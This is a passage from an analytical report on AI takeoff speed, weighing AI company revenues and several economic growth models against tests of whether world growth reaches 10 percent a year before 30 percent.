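Yudkowsky also objects that a field can attract a lot of money without any of it going to the idea that matters. While DeepMind built AlphaGo, other companies were spending billions on better software, but no comparable team was trying to build a similar system. He thinks someone could similarly spend $1 billion on the key approach to AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Figures for total AI investment can't rule this out, because they don't show how much goes to each approach.

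His other main objection is that regulation could keep AI products off the market. He says a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car, but the world could end a few years before the company would have been allowed to sell it. He does allow that AI could make money first. He can imagine somebody selling a superhuman translator to many people for six months without doubling world output. In 2021 he suggested that AI companions might be a hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years.

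Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less about whether profitable AI will come first than about whether it will grow large enough to speed up the whole economy. They discussed betting on almost exactly the lower threshold of the 10-before-30 test. Christiano proposed a year of 10 percent GWP growth "before doom" and called it very likely, though perhaps too late to be a helpful warning. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be "genuinely hard". He wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but agreed that 10 percent growth clearly caused by widespread AI would look like the start of Christiano's scenario.

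### Tens of trillions of dollars

Christiano has since said he expects general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before explosive growth begins. If takeoff is sudden instead, he thinks they will earn less before it, perhaps anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion.

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic values the work of the world's knowledge workers at about $40 trillion. If AI companies took in $10 trillion, their revenue would equal a quarter of that estimate.

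Christiano argues that revenue is already evidence for a gradual takeoff, even though it is still far below his marker. There are six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. Suppose that, under the sudden view, revenue before takeoff is equally likely to peak within any of the six. Revenue has passed $100 billion, and so four of the six, which had only a one-in-three chance of happening under that view. If it was nearly certain under the gradual view, the odds shift threefold towards a gradual takeoff. Someone who thought a gradual takeoff was 50 percent likely should now think it is 75 percent likely.

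This depends heavily on the range, which is Christiano's guess about what other people believe. Hardly anyone would have expected AI revenue to stop at $10 million, since even mediocre machine translation could earn more than that. If the range starts at $10 billion, passing $100 billion raises the probability only from 50 percent to 60 percent, a factor of 1.5 in the odds. Yudkowsky had already mentioned a $100 billion industry as a possibility.

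People who expect a sudden takeoff can also reply that today's language models are not the technology that will cause it, which would make revenue from these models weak evidence about the takeoff. Christiano answers that if such models transform the economy by themselves, takeoff will have been gradual whatever comes afterwards. This seems right, but $100 billion a year in revenue is a long way from transforming the economy.

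### How fast can AI output grow without skipping 10 percent?

Even very large revenue doesn't guarantee that growth will pass through 10 percent, because AI could go from a small share of the economy to a large one within a year or two. To show when this would happen, Christiano uses a simple example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output.

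The growth rates below are this report's calculations based on that example, not Christiano's own figures. Human output stays at 1. Each year, AI output either triples from a starting point of 1/81 or grows tenfold from a starting point of 0.001.

| Year | AI output, tripling | Total growth | AI output, growing tenfold | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/81 | | 0.001 | |
| 1 | 1/27 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.9% |
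| 2 | 1/9 | 7% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 20% | 1 | 82% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 10 | 450% |
| 5 | 3 | 100% | 100 | 818% |

If AI output triples every year, the takeoff passes the 10-before-30 test, because the economy grows 20 percent the year before it grows 50 percent. It narrowly fails the doubling test, because total output rises only 1.98-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling. It would pass that test too if human output grew by even 1 percent a year.

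If AI output grows tenfold every year, total growth goes from 9 percent one year to 82 percent the next, and the takeoff fails both tests. Total growth jumps even though AI's growth rate is constant, because AI is too small to affect the total much until shortly before it dominates.

The dividing line is 3.3. If AI output is *a* at the start of a year and multiplies by *k* during it, total output grows by

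*a*(*k* − 1)/(1 + *a*)

For growth to be below 10 percent, *a* must be less than 0.1/(*k* − 1.1). For growth to reach 30 percent the next year, *ka* must be at least 0.3/(*k* − 1.3). Both can be true only if *k* is more than 3.3. At exactly 3.3, if AI output started one year at 4.5 percent of human output and the next at 15 percent, total growth would be 10 percent in the first year and 30 percent in the second.

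If AI output multiplies by more than 3.3 a year, whether economic growth skips the 10–30 percent range depends on timing. For example, if AI output starts at 0.002 instead of 0.001 and grows tenfold a year, the whole economy grows 1.8, 18 and then 150 percent in successive years, which passes the test because the second year is within the range. If all starting points are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, growth skips the range about a quarter of the time when AI output multiplies by 4.7 a year, 44 percent of the time at 7.5, and half the time at 10.

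These numbers are for the case where human output doesn't grow. If it grows by 3 percent a year, the dividing line rises to about 4.2, because total growth starts closer to 10 percent.

Whether the world economy grows 10 percent a year before it grows 30 percent depends on how fast AI output is growing when it is about 1 to 5 percent of human output, or very roughly $1 trillion to $5 trillion a year. Faster growth before then can't make the economy skip the 10 percent stage, because AI output is still tiny.

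The example also shows a weakness in Christiano's marker. In the tenfold case, AI output reaches 0.1, or about $12 trillion, by the end of the year in which total growth is 9 percent. AI revenue could therefore pass $10 trillion and growth could still jump from 9 percent to 82 percent.

Real AI systems are not perfect substitutes for people. Many currently make human workers more productive, which would bring some of the growth forward and make takeoff more gradual. But the tasks that AI can't yet do cheaply could become bottlenecks and keep growth low throughout.

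### What AI companies earn

The best figures are for Anthropic and OpenAI, though the two sets differ a lot in quality. Anthropic published its accounts in late 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public. US rules require audited annual accounts in a share prospectus, but figures for part of a year are usually unaudited. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from unnamed people who have seen its finances.

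| Company and period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Part-year accounts |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Part-year accounts |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | $50 billion a year | Unnamed sources, run rate |

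The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives OpenAI's and warns that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

A run rate, or annualised revenue, projects recent sales over a whole year. OpenAI's run rate combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent product usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). At the end of September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it was nearing $70 billion. The later Hindustan Times report puts it at about $50 billion both then and two months later. The lower figure fits better with quarterly revenue of $10 billion, or $40 billion a year.

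Together, the two companies took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion, or about 0.09 percent of world output. This total leaves out AI revenue at Google, Microsoft, Chinese companies and many others, but even ten times as much would be less than 1 percent.

Most of this AI is not yet profitable. Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it then returned to a loss. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts that loss at $567 million and OpenAI's operating loss at $10.9 billion, more than OpenAI's revenue.

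Christiano's argument requires investors to expect large profits, not AI companies to be profitable at every stage. Investors evidently do expect them. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, and it has nearly $900 billion in spending commitments. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. But *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes investors who increasingly doubt that spending on data centres and chips will pay off soon. If investors stopped funding that spending, AI would grow more slowly, which would delay takeoff but also make economic growth less likely to skip the range from 10 to 30 percent a year.

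### Is AI growing faster than 3.3 times a year?

If revenue is a fair measure, AI's growth has sped up recently. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) adds together the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it had already grown 3.5-fold by August, a pace that would make it 7.5-fold over a full year.

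In 2021 Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, would soon earn somewhat less than $10 million a year and then double its revenue annually. Revenue from AI has since climbed through every level from millions of dollars to tens of billions, as he predicted, but several times faster than he expected.

Revenue growth has begun to slow. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 47 percent in the third, which would still be 4.7-fold growth if it continued for a year. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, but its run rate was then flat for two months, which Hindustan Times attributes largely to a disappointing new model. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, a hopeful forecast that is still slightly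 below 3.3-fold growth.

The more important question is whether AI revenue could still be more than tripling every year once it is in the trillions. Epoch AI notes that it is natural to expect growth to slow as the two companies approach the annual revenue of the world's largest firms, which is in the hundreds of billions of dollars. They would have to grow about ninefold to reach $1 trillion. If their growth slows on the way, as it has for almost every large company, AI revenue would grow through the trillions slowly enough to favour a gradual takeoff. The main reason to doubt this is that more capable AI could do work that today's systems can't, which would open up much larger markets.

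### Why revenue is not output

GDP counts value added, which is a company's revenue minus what it buys from other companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue but spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure. When it rents computers from a cloud company, the rent is part of both companies' revenue, so adding their revenues would count the rent twice.

Revenue can also overstate AI's effect on output when AI replaces work that people were already paid to do. If a firm stops paying translators $1 million a year and pays an AI company $1 million for the same translations, AI revenue rises by $1 million but total output doesn't change. Output rises only if the translators find other work or the firm gets more translation for its money.

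Revenue also understates what AI does. OpenAI told investors that only about 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that competing companies may earn much less than their products are worth to customers. If a lawyer uses a $200 subscription to save $2,000 of work, AI revenue includes only the $200. Companies that use their own AI for research may record no revenue from that use.

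Falling prices matter particularly for the 3.3 threshold. If AI companies halve their prices and their revenue triples, customers are buying six times as much AI work. AI output, measured in hours of human work replaced, may therefore be growing much faster than revenue, and economic growth could skip the 10–30 percent range even if revenue never more than triples. Official statistics would show this only if statisticians correctly adjusted prices for what the AI could do.

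### Wide adoption, ordinary growth

Many large companies now pay for AI. More than half of the Fortune 500 each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026. In total, more than 11,900 customers spent that much over the same period, up from about 950 a year earlier, Financial Express reports.

But $100,000 is little for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and might pay for one employee. Only about 250 customers spent $10 million or more, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Most large companies seem to have bought AI but not yet reorganised much around it, a step that took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies.

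World productivity growth has not visibly sped up either. World output is still growing by about 3 percent a year and population by a little under 1 percent, so output per person, a crude measure of productivity, is rising by only about 2 percent.

In *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Lee gave a 90 percent chance that US real GDP would grow by less than 3.5 percent in 2026. He contrasted this with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which GDP is "ballooning" by the end of 2027. He argued that if the scenario were close to right, some signs should appear by the end of 2026.

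Building AI has affected American growth more visibly than using it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, though it made up only about 4 percent of GDP. The economy grew at an annual rate of less than 2 percent in that period, so even 92 percent of its growth was a small amount. The investment also included computers and software unrelated to AI, and much of the equipment was imported, which reduces its contribution to American output.

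Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spend the same amount on data centres two years in a row, the second year's spending adds nothing to growth. To add one percentage point to world growth, they would have to spend about $1.2 trillion more than the year before.

AI use is also still too small to have much effect on world growth. The two companies' annualised revenue rose by about $90 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of that were extra output, it would have added less than 0.1 percentage points to world growth. On the same assumption, if their revenue kept multiplying by 3.3 a year, it would add 0.2 points in the next year, then 0.7, then 2.2, then about 7. World growth would reach 10 percent only in the fourth year.

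The record therefore supports Christiano's claim that large commercial uses come before transformative AI. It can't yet support his claim about growth, because both he and Yudkowsky would have expected the ordinary growth of 2026 with AI at its current size.

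## Do economic models reach 10 percent before 30 percent, or neither?

AI sales are still too small to show how fast the economy would grow if AI did much of the work, so economists use models to estimate that growth. In most models where AI ends up doing nearly everything, growth reaches 10 percent a year before it reaches 30 percent. In some models, growth passes 10 percent and then levels off. In the models with the lowest estimates, growth reaches neither threshold for at least several decades.

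Four models supply most of the numbers. Davidson published one for Open Philanthropy in 2023, and Epoch AI published *GATE* in 2025. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate economies that reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. Jones and Tonetti (2026), the most sceptical of the four, measure how much automation has added to American growth since 1950 and project that contribution forward in *Past Automation and Future A.I*.

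### Why the last tasks matter most

All four models treat the economy as a long list of tasks, which AI gradually takes over from people. The tasks are imperfect substitutes, so unlimited work on one can't replace all the others. The usual way to write this is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = (*a*₁*y*₁^*ρ* + *a*₂*y*₂^*ρ* + …)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is total output, each *y* is the amount of one task, and the weights *a* add up to 1. The exponent *ρ* equals (*σ* − 1)/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. In all four models, *σ* is below 1, so *ρ* is negative.

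In an example with two equally weighted tasks and *ρ* at −0.5, Davidson's best guess, total output is 1 when the amount of each task is 1. If AI does an unlimited amount of the first task, that task's term in the formula falls to zero, because a huge number raised to a negative power is almost nothing, and output rises to (0.5 × 1)^(−2), or 4. If the people who used to do the first task move to the second and double the amount of it, output rises to 8. It can't rise further until AI takes over some of the second task too.

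In a more pessimistic example, Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they value at a third of GDP. With their elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by a factor of 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or about 19 percent (they report 18 percent). The last column of the table applies the same formula to the other models' elasticities.

| Model | Elasticity between tasks | Gain from unlimited output of a third of GDP |
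|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | 0.67 | 125% |
| GATE, 2025 | 0.61 | 87% |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Jones and Tonetti, 2026 | 0.30 | 19% |

So a large part of the disagreement depends on one number, which nobody has measured well. Davidson calls his own evidence for it only weakly relevant. The 19 percent figure also depends on the replaced workers doing nothing else. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the amount of that work being done, the gain would be about 48 percent.

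Even if bottlenecks limit output, growth can be fast until output reaches that limit. Suppose AI does unlimited amounts of 95 percent of tasks and people must always do the rest. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that output would rise 3.6-fold and then stop rising. That increase would add about 3 percent a year if spread over 40 years, but nearly 14 percent a year if spread over ten. Even very strong bottlenecks therefore keep growth below 10 percent only if AI also takes over tasks slowly.

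### What happens when nothing needs a person

The limit disappears if machines can do every task. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain this with the simplest case, in which machines and people are perfect substitutes. Growth then depends on how many new machines a machine can build in a year. Extra output pays for more machines, which produce more output, and the number of people no longer limits growth.

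In their review of the literature, automating production is enough for this. The effects of automating only research are less certain, because research might still run into limits that more researchers can't remove. If AI does both, the machines multiply and improve, so growth keeps accelerating.

Land and minerals could still slow growth, since nobody can build more of them. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at less than 5 percent of the economy. In the version of their model with a fixed resource, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the resource's share of income. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, the economy would grow 20 percent a year with a 5 percent resource share, but only 10 percent with a 10 percent share. Scarce resources could therefore keep growth between the two thresholds permanently.

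### Davidson's two reports

In a 2021 report, Davidson examined whether growth could exceed 30 percent by 2100, but he didn't simulate a path to get there. He took standard models, which economists had designed to explain steady growth, and changed them so that capital could replace labour very effectively. Most then predicted explosive growth. He also found it plausible that slowing population growth would lead to stagnation if AI doesn't replace labour.

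Davidson's 2023 model does produce a path. It tracks "effective compute", the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by software efficiency. Davidson guesses that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them. Rising investment alone would produce that increase in about eight years. In the full model, AI also speeds up research and the economy, which cuts the time to about five years. Across 10,000 simulations with different assumptions, the median time was 2.9 years. A tenth of the simulations took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5.

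Open Philanthropy also published the model's median doubling times for world output at several points before full automation. The last column converts them to yearly growth rates.

| Years until AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of world output (years) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 169% |

If growth rises smoothly between these points, it spends about two and a half years between 10 and 30 percent, so it passes the 10-before-30 test. The same path narrowly fails Christiano's doubling test, because output rises only about 1.8-fold, rather than doubling, in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins. But the medians at different dates can come from different simulations, so no single run necessarily follows this path. The fastest runs could easily skip the 10-to-30 percent range.

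In the model, AI is used as soon as it is developed, workers move to new tasks immediately, and there is no regulation. Davidson says the missing delays strongly suggest that the growth figures in the table are too high. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that AI whose goals match its makers' would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20 percent of economic tasks to doing more than 95 percent. New technologies normally spread slowly, the workers and organisations that AI threatens would resist it, and people would be reluctant to hand over important decisions.

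Suppose, as a simplification, that AI is only as productive as the people it replaces and that those people move to the remaining tasks. Output then doubles whenever the share of tasks left to people halves. If AI's share of tasks rose steadily from 20 to 95 percent over ten years, output would grow by 10 percent in the first year, 18 percent in the fifth, 27 percent in the seventh and 38 percent in the eighth. Growth would stay between 10 and 30 percent for seven years. It would skip that range only if AI took over less than 9 percent of the tasks left to people in one year and at least 23 percent of those still left in the next.

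This leaves out buildings and machinery, which would take time to expand. It also assumes steady deployment, but Davidson thinks AI companies might keep their best systems for their own research and then release superhuman ones all at once.

### GATE

In GATE, investment in AI buys chips and research, which let AI do more tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. GATE also includes some costs that Davidson's model leaves out, particularly the high cost of expanding the stock of chips or other capital very quickly.

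*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), written by two people who worked on the model, describes its results as of June 2025. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, but it exceeds 30 percent only once AI can do roughly 50 to 70 percent. That favours a gradual takeoff, unless AI goes from doing very few tasks to more than half of them within about a year.

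Potlogea and Ho also tried making growth harder by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure how much AI will ever automate, and that workers who lose their tasks never move to others. Growth was then 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it still passed 30 percent around full automation. Of all the versions of the model, this one most clearly reaches 10 percent before 30 percent.

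The model's default dates are much less believable. By default, it predicts that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The IMF forecasts 3.4 percent for that year. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion total announced for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. These numbers are so high partly because the model assumes that an all-knowing planner makes the investment decisions and wants to reach full automation early.

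The error on investment is a reason to be careful with the link between automation and growth, though it doesn't show that the link is wrong. GATE has no regulation, no limits on how fast firms adopt new technology and no separate treatment of robots, which physical tasks would require. These omissions would tend to make its growth estimates too high. It also leaves out all productivity growth that doesn't come from AI, which would tend to lower the estimates.

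### Korinek and Suh's 18 percent

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do steadily harder tasks over time. If human work has a maximum difficulty, machines eventually pass it and reach AGI. Otherwise, there are always some tasks left for people.

In the "business-as-usual" scenario, the difficulty of tasks has no maximum, and output grows by about 2 percent a year. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task after 20 years. Wages collapse shortly before then, and growth settles at 18 percent a year. In an aggressive version, AGI takes five years and growth takes off sooner. A fourth scenario has a burst of automation followed by a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages fall there too, but they start to recover around year nine, as the economy builds enough capital to make labor scarce again.

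The 18 percent figure comes from how productive capital is. In the simulations, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year after full automation. Of that, 10 cents replace worn-out capital and 4 cents compensate people for waiting, which leaves 36 cents. Growth is half of this because people prefer not to postpone too much consumption. For long-run growth to reach 30 percent, a dollar of capital would have to produce about 74 cents a year.

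An economy whose growth settles at 18 percent a year passes 10 percent and never reaches 30 percent. But the result depends on how suddenly AGI arrives. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, automating every remaining task overnight would raise output by about 31 percent, even before anyone built more machines. If that happened on 1 January, growth would exceed 30 percent that year and then fall back, so the economy would not have grown 10 percent a year before it grew 30 percent.

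The main simulations have no regulation and no adjustment costs, beyond the time people need to save and invest. In extensions of the model, Korinek and Suh let society reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. They also add a fixed supply of minerals, which eventually stops growth, and automated research, which can make growth explode.

### The case for neither

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the 2026 model, agrees that AI is likely to be extremely important. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that computers can already invert a matrix at enormous speed, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He calls such tasks weak links and argues that AI must take over the vast majority of them before growth speeds up. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title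 from his essay.

In March 2026, Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines have improved at their tasks faster than people have at theirs, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in American business as a whole and at least 9.5 points in the computer industry. They then simulated the future under each rate, with new ideas and automation each leading to more of the other.

If AI continues the past pattern of the business sector as a whole, income per person grows only 2.5 percent a year in 2075. In the model's central version, growth eventually approaches 19 percent, but so slowly that no one alive today would see it reach 10 or 30 percent.

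If every machine improves as quickly as those in the computer industry, income per person grows 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040, and becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. With the model's 1 percent population growth, total output would grow just over 10 percent in 2040. In a simplified equation in the paper's appendix, growth takes about six years to rise from 10 to 30 percent, and it accelerates more slowly in the full simulation. So even the sceptics' fast case passes the 10-before-30 test, although its growth starts too high, at 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the normal rate.

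The historical estimates are sensitive to the estimated rate of automation. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the lower bound on machines' advantage in business as a whole drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The paper is also preliminary, and different versions seem to have given different figures. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes its prediction that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), written in July, describes the paper's fastest scenario as growth of 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will happen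 earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

Benjamin Jones, an economist who commented on Davidson's 2021 report, applies the weak-link argument to research. If AI can't speed up some steps of a research project, those steps limit how much faster new ideas arrive, according to the summary of his 2025 paper in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). This limit matters because most models that reach 30 percent growth rely on faster research. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last bottleneck will be checking AI's work, because someone still has to verify the result even if AI does 99 percent of a job.

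In the Asterisk debate, Clancy argues that displaced workers have historically moved to tasks machines couldn't do, which suggests that such bottlenecks could last a long time. But AI might learn to check results or choose research questions, and then these tasks would only delay the acceleration.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu gets the lowest figures. He estimates which tasks generative AI can help with and how much it would save on each. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites his 2025 conclusion that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. The figure falls below 0.53 percent once he accounts for tasks that are hard to learn because they depend on context and have no objective measure of success. Potlogea and Ho report that he estimates a gain in American GDP of less than 2 percent over ten years.

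The higher of Acemoglu's productivity figures is about 0.07 percentage points a year. AI's effect would have to be around a hundred times larger to lift world growth from 3 to 10 percent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 points a year, which is ten times his figure but only about a tenth of the increase needed.

Acemoglu's method works best for tools that make existing tasks somewhat cheaper. It doesn't estimate what would happen if AI could do most jobs, so it conflicts with the other models less than it appears to. Someone could accept his figure for the next ten years and still expect 10 percent growth in the 2040s.

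### Erdil and Besiroglu's replies

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review nine objections to explosive growth and find none decisive. Many, in their view, come without an estimate of how much they would slow growth. Land, energy and other scarce inputs must limit output at some point, but that limit may not be close enough to prevent a few years of 30 percent growth. They think people's preference for human-made goods is a weak objection if AI can do whatever a worker does.

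They take regulation more seriously. Governments could prevent explosive growth by restricting AI, but they would probably need lasting global cooperation. Every country would be tempted to defect, and training AI keeps getting cheaper, so more and more people could do it. This is a good argument that regulation won't stop AI everywhere forever, but a weaker argument against delays of ten or twenty years in medicine, law or construction, which could keep growth between 10 and 30 percent for longer.

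Erdil and Besiroglu's most useful reply is a calculation that doesn't depend on faster research. It assumes that an AI system can do everything an average American worker does, and that companies can build more such systems by investing. Long-run growth then depends on the share of output that people save and the cost of building one AI worker. They put that cost at around $15,000, based on estimates of the human brain's computing power and 2023 hardware prices. At that price, a savings rate of about 20 percent is enough for growth of 30 percent a year.

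With the same equation and savings rate, growth reaches 10 percent when an AI worker costs about $72,000, if we ignore depreciation. The cost would have to fall almost fivefold more for growth to reach 30 percent. This would take a little over two years if the cost halved every year, and growth could skip the range between 10 and 30 percent only if the cost fell far faster. These are long-run rates, which the economy would take time to reach.

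But the calculation starts with AI that already has no weak links. If the first AI that can fully replace a worker costs only $15,000, there would never be a period when AI workers are expensive. Growth would then reach 10 percent before 30 percent only if weaker AI had already raised it that far, or if companies took several years to build enough AI workers.

Weak links may not rule out explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite them, as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

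### Odds and surveys

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". They report that Davidson's 2021 estimate was 30 percent, assuming sufficiently advanced AI exists. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Erdil and Besiroglu's also accounts for the chance that such AI never arrives. In 2025, Potlogea and Ho gave no single figure, but considered anyone below 1 percent or above 99 percent overconfident.

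Economists who forecast long-run growth have predicted much slower growth. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find in 2021, they forecast on average that output per person would grow by 2.1 percent a year until 2100. Every economist surveyed was at least 90 percent sure that this growth would average less than 5 percent a year.

The survey is weaker evidence against explosive growth than it looks. It showed the experts growth figures for the 20th century and didn't mention advanced AI. It also asked for the average growth rate over many decades, and 75 years of 2 percent growth followed by five years of 30 percent would average only about 3.6 percent.

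A question about the highest growth in any single year is more useful for judging whether 10 percent comes before 30. Metaculus forecasters expect the century's fastest annual growth to be 11.3 percent, which is between the two thresholds. Growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI economies also ends up in that range.

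## What could make growth jump past 10 percent, and how likely is it?

Economic models mostly assume that AI takes over tasks one after another and that firms use each new system as soon as it exists. Growth could jump from below 10 percent to above 30 if either assumption is badly wrong. AI laboratories might automate their own research long before they automate anyone else's work. Someone might discover a missing ingredient that turns weak systems into strong ones. Regulators, cautious customers or the laboratories themselves might keep capable systems out of use for years. AI might also be of little use in most jobs until it can do the whole job.

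### AI that does AI research

AI researchers do nearly all of their work on computers, so AI could take over their jobs well before it takes over nursing or plumbing. AI might then improve faster and faster while the rest of the economy hardly changed, and output could jump once the laboratories released the improved AI. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the wider economy. Partly for that reason, in 2023 he gave about a 25 percent chance that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them in less than a year, assuming it reaches that point by 2100.

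Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) estimates that the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount done by people. This makes little difference to the total while AI's share is tiny, but once AI does about as much thinking as people, total research effort starts to grow at close to AI's rate. MacAskill expects this to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

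A century of growth compressed into ten years could still be a gradual takeoff. If output per person normally grows by 2 percent a year, it multiplies about sevenfold in a century. Growing that much in ten years would require about 22 percent a year, which is between the 10 and 30 percent thresholds. Growing that much in five years would require about 49 percent a year, which is above both.

Whether AI research keeps speeding itself up depends on the returns to research effort. Suppose AI does all the research in a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. Each discovery makes the software more efficient, so the same chips do more research, but new ideas also get harder to find. Let *S* be the total research done so far. If efficiency doubles *r* times whenever *S* doubles, then efficiency is proportional to *S^r*, and research proceeds at the rate

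d*S*/d*t* = *kS^r*

where *k* is a constant and *r* is the return to research effort. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research more than pays for the next one, and progress accelerates even though nobody adds a chip or hires a researcher. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down.

The equation implies that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula to estimates made or collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

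| Basis of the estimate | Return (*r*) | Time for ten doublings | Time for the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 21 years | 4.1 years |
| Tadepalli's own estimate | 1.07 | 8.2 years | 7.6 months |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 5.7 years | 2.9 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 3.5 years | 2 weeks |

A return barely above one would therefore produce an explosion only in a technical sense, since ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, would take eight years instead of ten. At a return of 1.89, the change would be abrupt, and the last eightfold improvement would take less than three months.

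Tadepalli's full model is more realistic because some research tasks always need people, though their share shrinks as AI improves. In this model, an explosion happens only if AI becomes more efficient at the tasks it already does and the share of tasks needing people shrinks fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks hold up the research, and if AI only learns new tasks, the laboratory has to divide the same chips among more of them. Each requirement has its own return, and both returns must be above one.

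Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the shrinking human share. In 200,000 simulations with different inputs, both returns were above one 49 percent of the time. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only show how much the published evidence disagrees. Disagreement about how fast efficiency is improving affects the result most. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out the chips that laboratories need for training and experiments, which could hold research back even if AI did all the thinking.

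Equations like this one make progress infinite on a particular date if the return is above one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this can happen only if the time between one AI system and the better one it builds shrinks towards zero. If building and testing a new system always takes at least a month, progress can be extremely fast but never infinite. Ord also gives equations in which progress stays faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity. His results make a literal singularity less likely, but they do little to support a gradual takeoff, because the economy's growth rate only has to more than triple within a year to skip the range from 10 to 30 percent.

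### What the laboratories report

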